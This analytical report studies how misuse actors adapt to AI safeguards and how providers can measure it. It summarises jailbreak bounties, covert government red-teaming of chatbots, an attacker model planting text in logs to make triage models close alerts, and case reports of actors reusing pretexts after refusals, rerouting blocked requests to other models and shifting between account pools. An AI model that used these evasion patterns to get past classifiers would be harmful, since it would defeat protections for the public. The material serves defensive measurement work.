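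Predictable inspections reduced total hake sales by an estimated 6.0 points, compared with 19.2 points for unpredictable ones. The 6.0-point reduction was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but the difference between the two estimates was statistically significant ($p = 0.036$). Vendors who could anticipate a visit could sell at another market in their circuit or on another day. Within circuits, the same vendor sold more hake in the markets where she had not met inspectors and was less likely to hide it there. This comparison is weaker because the government, rather than the researchers, chose which markets in a circuit to inspect.

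Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that more frequent inspections were less effective because vendors learned faster. Weekly inspections reduced sales by 16.2 points, and twice-weekly inspections reduced them by 7.0. This finding is only suggestive, because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.28$).

The evidence that vendors changed their methods is stronger. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid it or claimed it was frozen. That figure alone could reflect selection, since many open sellers may have quit. But in comparison markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one, the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake after inspections began. Because the researchers had assigned inspections at random, vendors who had always hidden their fish should have been about equally common in both groups. The inspections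 therefore caused at least some of the evasion. Six months later, when hake was legal again, the shoppers found no stalls hiding fish.

Evasion may have grown because vendors learned from each visit, but this is less certain. After a fourth inspection, almost every vendor who still sold hake hid or "froze" it, which fits the model. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had not specified their tests of learning in advance, and vendors who had been inspected four times were also observed later in the month.

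Evasion also spread beyond the inspected markets. In comparison markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4% of vendors hid or "froze" their hake, possibly because they had heard about the inspections from other vendors. An analyst who used only these nearby markets for comparison would have underestimated how much evasion the inspections caused. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found no clear evidence that hake sales had moved to markets without inspections.

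The shoppers' reports were credible partly because the researchers never told the government which vendors had sold them fish. If fines had followed the shoppers' visits, vendors would have had reason to turn strangers away, and the measure would have stopped working. The method was also limited because the shoppers could not ask how much hake a vendor sold without arousing suspicion and could not safely look for bribery.

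### Misspelled tags on Instagram

Sometimes the response to a control is visible in the content users post. In 2012, after press reports about posts that promoted eating disorders, Instagram announced plans to limit them. It blocked searches for some hashtags and attached warnings to others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016, *#thyghgapp*) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had begun altering the spellings of the restricted tags, and that the alterations became more complex over time.

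An altered spelling of a restricted tag is more informative than a block count because it points to the rule the user may be avoiding. If someone writes "anarexia" where others used to write "anorexia", an analyst can link the two tags and check whether the new one became common before or after the restriction. The analyst can then see where the missing posts went, whereas a total of posts under the restricted tags would show only the decline.

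Spelling is still imperfect evidence of motive. Some people misspell a tag by mistake, and others copy a spelling because their friends use it. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, point out that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. An odd spelling may therefore start as a way around a search ban and persist because it signals membership. Researchers could check whether users also altered related tags that Instagram had not restricted.

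Stewart and colleagues also found, in more than two million posts, that altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals, and that newcomers drove this trend by adopting the most extreme versions as they joined. The community's language could therefore change a great deal even if most established members kept their own spellings. The newcomers' behavior counts as learning if they copied spellings that had helped others avoid the restrictions, but not if they copied them only to fit in.

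Chancellor and colleagues found that participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used altered tags. The restrictions may have strengthened those communities. Selection could also explain the difference, because the most committed members had the most reason to learn a new spelling while casual users left.

### What an AI provider can borrow

A provider with several models can count misuse attempts on all of them, much as Enders and Sandler counted several kinds of attack. It would then notice if people moved from its strongest model to an older one. If its safeguard reacts to particular terms, it can also search for altered versions of them. But modern classifiers classify requests by meaning, and the fraudster's "customer notice" contains no misspelling that would link it to his earlier requests.

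Covert measurement is hard to copy for AI misuse. The Chilean shoppers could observe what offenders did because they dealt directly with the vendors. A provider's testers can send disguised requests and record how many the classifier misses, which measures its recall for those disguises but not how many misuse actors use them. The closest equivalent to the shoppers would be an investigator who poses as a customer of people selling AI-written phishing emails. The investigator might find out which company's model a seller uses, but would learn nothing about misuse actors who work only for themselves.

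The weighted displacement quotient requires a count from the places where actors might go. Police usually have one, because burglary victims in the next street report to the same force. An AI provider doesn't, so it can calculate only the quotient's denominator. With a rival's figures and a stable background trend, the quotient for the 450 missing plain attempts in the earlier example would be −1 if they had all moved to the rival and 0 if they had all stopped.

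The crime studies also don't show how common displacement is among misuse actors. A person can open another chatbot in a minute, much less time than a burglar needs to learn the streets of another town, although a method that worked on the first chatbot may fail on the second. Diffusion of benefits may be weaker among misuse actors too, because it depends largely on offenders' uncertainty about where a control applies. Misuse actors can often reduce that uncertainty by testing another model at the risk of losing only an account, whereas a burglar who tests an unfamiliar house risks arrest.

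## Experiments in which the attackers are known

An experimenter who recruits attackers, or builds one in software, can record every request they send, including those that the classifier misses. The experimenter can then count how many tries the attackers made and how many worked, neither of which can be learned from a provider's count of blocked requests. It is harder to know how closely people who attack a system for a prize or a salary resemble those who do it to cause harm.

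### Persistence after a refusal

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling the companies that run them. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help planning either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, with two platforms randomly assigned to each scenario. All four responded with safeguards, such as refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common methods and obtained a plan from each platform in under 12 hours.

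FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company told GAO that about a third of the agency's 300-odd prompts had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and the rest had been redirected towards something safer. By that count, the investigators continued through about a hundred refusals. A tally of refusals would show about a hundred successes for the safeguard, even though all the prompts together made up one successful attempt to get around it.

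Account enforcement didn't stop the investigators either. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

GAO sensibly withheld its prompts so that nobody could reuse them, but this means outsiders can't tell whether the investigators learned from the refusals. They may have used each refusal to work out what to ask next, or tried a list of known methods until one worked. The result is strong evidence that determined people may keep trying after a refusal, but much weaker evidence about whether they learn from refusals.

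According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO's report includes no verification of this by anyone outside OpenAI. Replaying old requests also leaves out what the investigators would have tried next, which is what the original test mainly measured.

Four successes in four tests do not establish a success rate. If the tests were independent and each had the same chance of success, $p$, the chance of four successes would be $p^4$. A success rate of only 50% would produce that result one time in 16, so the data do not firmly rule out a rate that low. The tests were also not independent, because one agency ran them all with similar knowledge. Estimating a rate for misuse actors would also require a sample of misuse actors. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms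 Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons among platforms.

### An attacker that sees only the verdict

A simulated attacker can repeat the same kind of attempt many times, so researchers can study retries more closely. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built one to test language models that triage security alerts. A triage model reads alerts about a company's computers and closes those it classifies as harmless, so human analysts never see them. In test G11, another language model played an intruder who controls some of the text in the logs. It wrote a text, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again if the case was still open.

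Canale tested two triage models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, and excluded the attack cases that the models wrongly closed without any interference. The table compares the results for the remaining cases with the results expected from repetition alone, assuming that every attempt on every case has the same chance of success as the first.

| Triage model | Attempts allowed | Cases closed | Predicted from repetition |
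|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite (27 cases) | 1 | 6 (22%) | |
| | 4 | 10 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| | 8 | 15 (56%) | 23 (87%) |
| Gemini 4 (24 cases) | 1 | 4 (17%) | |
| | 4 | 4 (17%) | 12 (52%) |

An attacker with feedback did worse than predicted for an attacker that learns nothing, because some cases are much easier to close than others, and the easy ones are closed first. With Gemini 4, the attacker closed four of the 24 cases on the first attempt, then none of the other 20 in three more attempts each. If every attempt had a one-in-six chance of success, 60 straight failures would occur about once in 56,000 tests.

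The flash-lite results are harder to interpret. The success rate among cases still open fell from 22% on the first attempt to about 7% per attempt on the next three, and was about 8% on the last four. Suppose that almost any text would have closed four of the cases, and that each attempt on the other 23 had a fixed 8% chance. An attacker that never learned would then close about 6, 11 and 15 cases after one, four and eight attempts, very close to the actual 6, 10 and 15. But if the remaining cases were getting steadily harder, a constant success rate would mean that the attacker was improving. Comparing it with a second attacker that wrote as many texts without seeing any verdicts would help distinguish these explanations.

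"Repetition" here means writing a new text without using information from earlier verdicts. Sending the same text again would probably have achieved little against flash-lite, since a repeated run of the triage stage gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts. Gemini 4 was less consistent, so a few of its closures may not have been caused by the attacker's text.

Most attempts backfired, with the triage model calling the case malicious after 85% of those against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4. Someone who only counted detections would have seen a burst of them while the attacker was finding a way through. Canale suggests using these detections as a warning signal. A fixed rule that let the model close only lower-risk alerts, and only when it was at least 90% confident, cut the attacker's success rate after eight attempts against flash-lite from 56% to 30%.

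The companies, employees and intrusions were all simulated, and the attacker was a small model. It also received a clear verdict every time, whereas a chatbot user who gets a vague answer may not know whether a safeguard intervened.

### Whole sessions in a password game

If probing is noisy, a provider can look for it across a session instead of judging each prompt alone. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Players must enter the correct password to advance, so the researchers did not need a jury to decide whether an attack had worked. Over five weeks in late 2024, they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions, each consisting of one player's prompts on one level. They randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three tasks for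 the model, and varied the order of the middle levels, which had different defences.

Pfister and colleagues then examined the attacks that had got past every defence when each prompt was judged separately. They estimated that ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because most of the players behind them had already set off the defences several times.

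A simple calculation shows why counting flags works. If each of ten prompts in a session has the same independent chance $q$ of a flag, the chance of at least three flags is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{10}{j}q^j(1-q)^{10-j}$$

This comes to 95% for an attacker whose prompts each have a 50% chance of a flag, and about 1% for an ordinary user whose prompts each have a 5% chance. The rule therefore separates the two far better than a single flag does.

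However, flags on a real user's prompts are unlikely to be independent of one another. Suppose one ordinary user in ten works on a sensitive subject and has a 50% chance of a flag on every prompt, while the other nine are never flagged. The average flag rate is still 5%, but the rule now ends more than 9% of ordinary sessions. Pfister and colleagues had no real multi-prompt sessions from ordinary users, so they built artificial ones by drawing single prompts independently. This method leaves out cases such as a biologist rewording the same blocked question four times, so it probably understates how many ordinary sessions the rule would end in practice. Players might also have behaved differently if they had known that a third flag would end the session.

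The game also produced a pattern that looks like selection. On average, players got through more levels when the model was a general chatbot than when it only summarised text. Yet among players who reached the final level, 2.9% beat the general chatbot, while 6.3% beat the summariser. The general chatbot's easier early levels may have let more weak players reach the end. An analyst who saw only the final level might conclude that the general chatbot was better defended.

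### Bounties for getting past classifiers

Extracting a password does no harm in itself. Anthropic has run tests closer to the misuse it worries about, in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological and other weapons past its classifiers. It was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a whole list of forbidden questions.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two of these tests. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for one method that would draw detailed answers to ten questions, for a reward of up to \$15,000. None succeeded. The second was a public demonstration in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people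 did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal method.

The successes may have come late because participants learned from their failures. They had unusually good feedback, since an automated grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. But working through eight levels takes time even for a person who learns nothing new about the classifier. Anthropic also announced prizes of \$10,000 and \$20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted stronger participants or encouraged existing ones to work harder.

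Four out of 339 is also an unreliable success rate. The number of participants Anthropic reports equals the number who passed the first question, so the total may leave out people who failed it.

The difference between no successes in the first test and one in the public demonstration could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that the first system was stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first test, estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and cautions that self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high. If participants find universal methods at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public demonstration, a test of 4,720 hours would still find none 28% of the time. The two tests also differed in their questions and feedback, which could also have affected the results.

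Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts against the system presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries, but this rate depends heavily on how the testers work. If they used a script to double the number of queries by adding useless variants, the rate would halve without the system being any safer.

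The 198,000 figure also depends on who counts as a tester. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using their free access for other purposes. This is reasonable for measuring the effort put into a bounty, but a provider that used the same filter to find misuse actors would miss anyone skilled enough to be refused rarely.

### Time to bypass as a measure

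The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, often reports how long its experts need to get past a safeguard. This time is easier to compare across models than a rate per query, because sending more useless prompts doesn't improve it.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to bypass the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The improvement applied only to certain kinds of malicious request, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

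An average would hide much of the variation in jailbreak times. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), reports times of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models, depending on the provider. Some requests that companies have worked less hard to block take only about 10 minutes. A misuse actor making one of those requests may therefore not need to adapt.

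The most recent result comes from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article that The Star ran in May 2026. The institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Anthropic's demonstration took 3,700 hours, but that total combines the time of hundreds of people, most of whom failed, and the task required detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The institute's testers are specialists with their own software, which sent thousands of automated prompts in another test, so an hour of their work can include far more attempts than an hour of typing by hand.

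Average times are also misleading if analysts include only the tests that succeed. Suppose five teams each have 10 hours, and two of them find a bypass, one after 2 hours and the other after 4. The average time among the successes is 3 hours, but the five teams worked for 36 hours and found two bypasses, or one per 18 hours. Analysts have to include the unsuccessful teams for the same reason that they have to include actors who give up when they analyze a provider's own data.

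People can also disagree about what counts as a bypass. Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The time to bypass was very short if his examples count, but under Anthropic's standard no bypass had yet been shown.

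### From recruited attackers to real ones

These tests show that people can get past current safeguards after repeated refusals, and some give a rough idea of how long it takes and what feedback the attackers had. They make disguise a plausible explanation whenever a provider's block count falls. They can't show that disguise caused a particular fall, because none of the people tested were the misuse actors in that provider's records.

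Testers and misuse actors have different incentives, so misuse actors may be either more or less persistent than testers. A bounty hunter is paid to defeat one classifier and gains nothing by using another company's model. A fraudster only wants the emails, so switching to another model may be his easiest response, and a test confined to one system cannot record that. He also needs an answer that is good enough to use. Anthropic found that some bypasses reduced a model's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to as low as 32%. A tester may still win a prize with such a method, while a misuse actor might abandon it. But someone with a strong ideological motive may persist for much longer than a tester would for a \$15,000 prize.

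Testers also have less to fear than misuse actors. Participants in a bounty have permission to attack, and during its public demonstration Anthropic did not change its classifiers or act against people who repeatedly triggered them. A misuse actor risks losing an account, and possibly a police investigation, so he may send fewer prompts and stop sooner. GAO's investigators worked covertly, but they used paid American accounts. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it considers such accounts lower risk than free or foreign ones and moderates accordingly, FedScoop reports. Someone with a free or foreign account might have faced stricter safeguards.

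Bounty participants also know that a classifier is in place and which questions they must get the model to answer, and many have practised on other systems. A first-time misuse actor may not even realise that a classifier, rather than the model, blocked the request.

These tests can be defended on the grounds that most of the differences make the testers more dangerous than the average misuse actor. If specialists with good feedback and no fear of a ban need six hours, an ordinary fraudster will probably need longer. The test results would then be a useful upper estimate of what one misuse actor can achieve in a given time. Anthropic similarly thinks that the grader and the unchanging classifiers in its demonstration made success easier than it would be in reality.

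The reply is persuasive for an individual but much less so for a population. Suppose 10,000 misuse actors each spend an hour on a system and are a tenth as productive as the participants in Anthropic's demonstration. If success depends only on total hours, there is about a 24% chance that at least one of them finds a universal method, which the others can then copy in minutes. The estimate may also be too low for a well-funded criminal group or a government, which could hire people as skilled as the testers to work for months.

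An upper estimate of ability is still useful for judging how quickly a change could have happened. If disguised requests begin to get through ten minutes after an update that takes experts six hours to bypass, many ordinary users are unlikely to have each worked out a new method. They more likely had the disguise already, or copied it from someone who did.

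## Case reports that show how actors responded

Some providers publish case reports about misuse actors, based on their own logs and investigations. Unlike Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, a case report can follow one actor from a refusal to the next request and may include the actor's code or stated reasons.

### Process tracing

Political scientists often have to explain an event that happened only once. One method they use is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of a researcher's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Collier describes four tests for such evidence, adapted from Bennett, who built on Van Evera's 1997 categories.

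A hoop test can rule out an explanation. If a safeguard made a fraudster switch to another model, he must have switched after he encountered the safeguard or heard about it, so a switch a week earlier would rule out this explanation. If he switched a week later, the explanation would still be possible, but he may have had a different reason, such as the other company cutting its price.

A smoking-gun test can strongly confirm an explanation. The explanation would pass if the fraudster had messaged a partner that he was switching because the old model kept refusing. The lack of such a message would count only slightly against the explanation, because few people write down their reasons where a provider can read them.

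Collier also describes straw-in-the-wind tests, which give weak evidence either way, and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and eliminate its rivals. Bayes' rule shows how the four differ. For an explanation $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures how diagnostic the evidence is. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the explanation starts with a 50% chance of being true.

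| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding the evidence | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, since the same evidence can be strong or weak depending on what the researcher already knows. He adds in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. The fraudster may have switched because of both the refusals and the price cut, so even a frank message about refusals would not rule out the price cut as a cause.

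The political scientist Dowding points out that causal inference from a single case also involves claims about what would have happened otherwise. Attributing the switch to the refusals means claiming that the fraudster would not have switched without them, which no log can record.

### Reusing what worked

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an actor linked to China who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a computer system that the actor had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would be unsafe. The actor asked again with an innocent-sounding reason and received useful help. For several weeks, the actor then gave the same reason in many requests about phishing and other attacks.

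The conversations show the same actor pursuing the same aim before and after the refusal. A count of refusals would show only one refusal followed by requests that looked harmless, as if the refusal had put the actor off. The actor's continued presence rules out selection, and the wording changed straight after the refusal, as adaptation requires. The actor also kept reusing the pretext that had worked, which points to learning, because an actor who picked pretexts at random would be less likely to keep returning to it.

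Google Threat Intelligence Group writes only that the actor "appeared to learn". This caution is justified because the actor may have already known the pretext and planned to use it whenever Gemini refused. An Iranian group that met safety responses from Gemini also used various innocent-sounding pretexts, so the idea is probably not rare. The case for learning would be stronger with evidence that the actor had tried several pretexts and dropped the ones that failed, but Google doesn't report any.

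An AI laboratory went about the same task more systematically. According to Anthropic, the laboratory wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which other companies can use to train their own models. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to obtain them. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger operation using the techniques that had succeeded.

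A provider that only counted rejections would have seen a burst of about 12,000, followed by heavier traffic with a lower rejection rate. It might have concluded that an attack had failed and ordinary customers had arrived, or that its classifier had gotten worse. A trial followed by a larger run using the techniques that had worked fits learning much better than persistence alone.

Under the definitions used here, the 12,000 linked requests count as one attempt. If the laboratory had spread them over accounts that the provider couldn't connect, the provider would have seen thousands of methods disappear while a few continued. That would have looked like selection, but the actual process was learning, because one actor compared the methods and chose among them.

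Some of the laboratory's successes could still have been luck. If every request had a 0.5% chance of getting through regardless of its technique, about 60 of the 12,000 would succeed, and those 60 techniques would work no better than the others on a second try. The success rate in the larger operation would show how much was luck, but Anthropic doesn't give it. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because the laboratory presumably would not have scaled up techniques that kept failing.

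### Leaving Fable for less protected models

Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, wanted to improve its models' cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM 5.3. Its researchers built hacking challenges from public data on software vulnerabilities and tried to get strong American models to solve them, so Zhipu could train on the answers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried Fable but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Employees then moved to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and to another American company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

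Counts from Fable alone would have made it look as if Zhipu had stopped. Counts from all of Anthropic's models would have shown the move to Opus 4.6, but Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade answers that the other company's model produced. Most of the work Zhipu had wanted from Fable therefore went to a competitor, whose traffic Anthropic's counts do not cover.

The employees' stated reason is the closest that any of these cases comes to proof of adaptation, if Anthropic interpreted it correctly. Anthropic doesn't quote the employees or explain how it learned their reasons. Other motives may have contributed. Anthropic gives no date for the switch, so Fable's temporary withdrawal in June may have pushed Zhipu towards other models. Zhipu might also have chosen an older model anyway, because grading is fairly routine work.

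The Zhipu case is apparently the only one in Anthropic's September report that involved Fable or a model of its class. So at least one actor tried Fable and then settled for less protected models, but the actors in the other cases may never have tried it.

### A platform that rerouted its customers' requests

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was due to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Customers were sensitive to blocked requests, so the platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

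Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then extended the rerouting and wrote a test for it. The test ran prompts that Claude normally rejects through the platform, and it failed if any of them reached Claude.

As the rerouting took effect, Anthropic would have recorded fewer blocked biology requests from the platform. Without seeing the code, it could have concluded that the scientists had stopped asking. The test is close to doubly decisive evidence that the developers wanted these requests to go to other models, since it is hard to think of another reason to write it. But it doesn't show how many requests the platform rerouted or whether those models answered them.

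The platform's developers adapted by moving requests to another provider, but its customers may not have changed what they did. A scientist could have typed the same questions as before without knowing which company's model answered them. Someone who interviewed every scientist on the platform might therefore find no change in behaviour.

The developers told Claude that the new code was meant to reduce excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of it. They may have been partly sincere, because classifiers do block harmless research and the developers wanted to keep their customers. The rerouting is a response to Anthropic's classifier whatever the developers' motive. Motive matters more for deciding whether the customers were misuse actors, and Anthropic says it doesn't assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

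The ban's effect on the rerouting is less certain. The developers had built the original fallback before the ban, so the ban cannot have caused it. They extended it afterwards, but they might have done so without the ban.

The research on the virus also continued, and later documents emphasised a loss of biological function instead of a gain. The change in wording may have been an attempt to avoid attention, or it may have described the work accurately, so it is only weak evidence that the actors adapted.

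### An operation that went ahead after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on a campaign that closely followed that plan.

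In the outcome data, the refusal and the silence after it would look like the actor's exit. The model had no obvious reason to refuse the request to edit a report, so that request would have changed the impression only if someone had read it.

A user can claim anything in a prompt, so OpenAI looked for evidence elsewhere. According to the status report, the campaign had launched a very unusual hashtag. If so, the hashtag should have appeared in public, so searching for it was a hoop test. Investigators found it in small numbers on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to images that matched themes in the plan. Several of the accounts that posted it were created in the same weeks. Because the phrase was so rare, finding it is also strong evidence that the campaign existed.

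It is less clear how the operators planned the campaign without ChatGPT. They may have used another AI model, which would be displacement, or written the plan themselves. They may also have intended to run the campaign whether or not ChatGPT helped, in which case the refusal would have changed very little.

Some evidence supports displacement. In other reports, the user described teams that ran open Chinese models on their own computers. One account that used the hashtag on Pixiv labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models do not appear to have produced them. But a team can use AI for cartoons without using it for planning, so this evidence doesn't show how the operators responded to the refusal.

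The campaign attracted little attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most-viewed image on Pixiv had 108. The refusal may not explain this, because the user's unit seems to have had poor results in general. By the user's own account, fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

### Did safeguards keep an influenza researcher on weaker models?

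Anthropic makes a stronger causal claim about a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher disguised their location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes the use of these models to its biology classifiers and concludes that its safeguards are robust enough to "force researchers to use weaker and less safeguarded models".

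Block counts would not have revealed this case, because Anthropic doesn't mention any blocked request from the researcher. The logs show which models the researcher used and when. To show that the classifiers forced the choice of model, they would also need to contain a refusal on a stronger model or some sign that the researcher expected one, and Anthropic describes neither.

The only switch it describes is the researcher's move to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anyone who relies on a retired model has to move to another, whatever they think of classifiers. The switch is therefore about equally likely whether or not the safeguards influenced the researcher, so it is very weak evidence on that question.

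A wish to avoid classifiers would not clearly explain why the researcher chose Haiku as the replacement over Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so the researcher probably had access to this stronger model, and Anthropic lists it among the older models with less stringent safeguards. Haiku is also cheap, and Anthropic estimates that the researcher mainly received clerical help with data analysis and study design, for which a small model may have been enough.

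The lack of a reported refusal is meaningful only if Anthropic would have found and mentioned one. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British education research centre, advises researchers to judge in each case whether a lack of evidence for something suggests that it didn't happen. Anthropic had the researcher's messages and was arguing that its classifiers had determined which models the researcher used. It would naturally have cited a blocked request on a stronger model, so the lack of one counts against the claim, though not decisively, because Anthropic left many details out of these cases.

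Anthropic's explanation could still hold if the researcher had tested the stronger models from another account, or had heard from colleagues that those models refused such work. TASO's guide warns that the more an analyst modifies a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to test what the new version implies. Here, the new version implies that Anthropic could find a linked account with blocked requests, or a message that mentions the classifiers.

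It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the safeguards may have limited the help available to the researcher without affecting which model the researcher chose. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block help with the kind of experiment the researcher was planning, so the researcher's requests would probably have been refused there.

Users could still do some work on dangerous viruses with stronger models. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the application focused on weakening the virus.

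### Linking accounts to actors

After a ban, it can be hard to tell even whether an actor has left. The Chinese technology company Alibaba ran the largest unauthorised distillation operation that Anthropic has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, one of which had nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the other.

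In a count of accounts, this would look like nearly 5,000 users leaving while others became busier. Anthropic could recognise it as displacement only because it had linked both groups of accounts to Alibaba. The speed of the move suggests that Alibaba had set up the reserve accounts before the ban, so the ban probably redirected traffic to them but did not prompt their creation.

Anthropic gives no daily figures for the two pools before and after the ban, so it is unclear how much of the traffic moved. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies, so those companies may have caused part of any increase in the second pool.

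Providers record activity by account, but exit, learning and displacement describe how actors behave. A single actor may hold thousands of accounts, as Alibaba did, and many people may share one account. The grant application written with Opus 5 came from an account that a reseller used for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

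If a provider treats a shared account as one person, it can mistake selection for adaptation. For example, a reseller's account might have 12 customers who send equal numbers of requests. Six ask plainly, and six have always disguised what they want. If an update drives away the six who ask plainly, the disguised share of the account's requests rises from half to all. The account then looks like one person who learned to hide their purpose, although no customer changed method.

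Some accounts used for misuse belong to people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic describes data thieves who stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An analyst who didn't know about the theft would have seen attacks suddenly start coming from an ordinary business account.

Even the person who sends a request may not know that it goes to Claude. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's own. A misuse actor who left Claude for Kimi could have reappeared in Claude's logs under one of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Moonshot used. Anthropic might then have counted an actor it had already driven away as a new one.

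Investigators can link accounts through shared internet connections or other infrastructure, as Anthropic did in some of its surveillance cases. But resellers put unrelated customers on the same infrastructure, so investigators can mistake them for one actor.

Providers can also link accounts that send similar requests. Alibaba's software inserted the same instruction into every request, which would make its traffic easy to recognise. But an actor who rewrites such an instruction after an update is no longer matched to the group, while anyone who copies it is added by mistake. A provider that links accounts by their methods will therefore tend to lose track of the actors who adapt.

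The best kind of link depends on the behaviour under study. Links based on infrastructure are safer when the provider wants to know whether actors changed their wording. They are less reliable for finding actors who return after a ban, because those actors have an obvious reason to change their connections and payment details. The operator of the biology platform was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks of the ban. The platform's customers also continued to reach Claude through intermediaries with zero data retention, so there was no stored text to help identify them.

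Linked accounts may also have different purposes. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for military drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Counting all nine as misuse accounts would greatly exaggerate the amount of misuse, but investigators who looked only at the ninth could not tell whether the people behind it were still using Claude after it closed.

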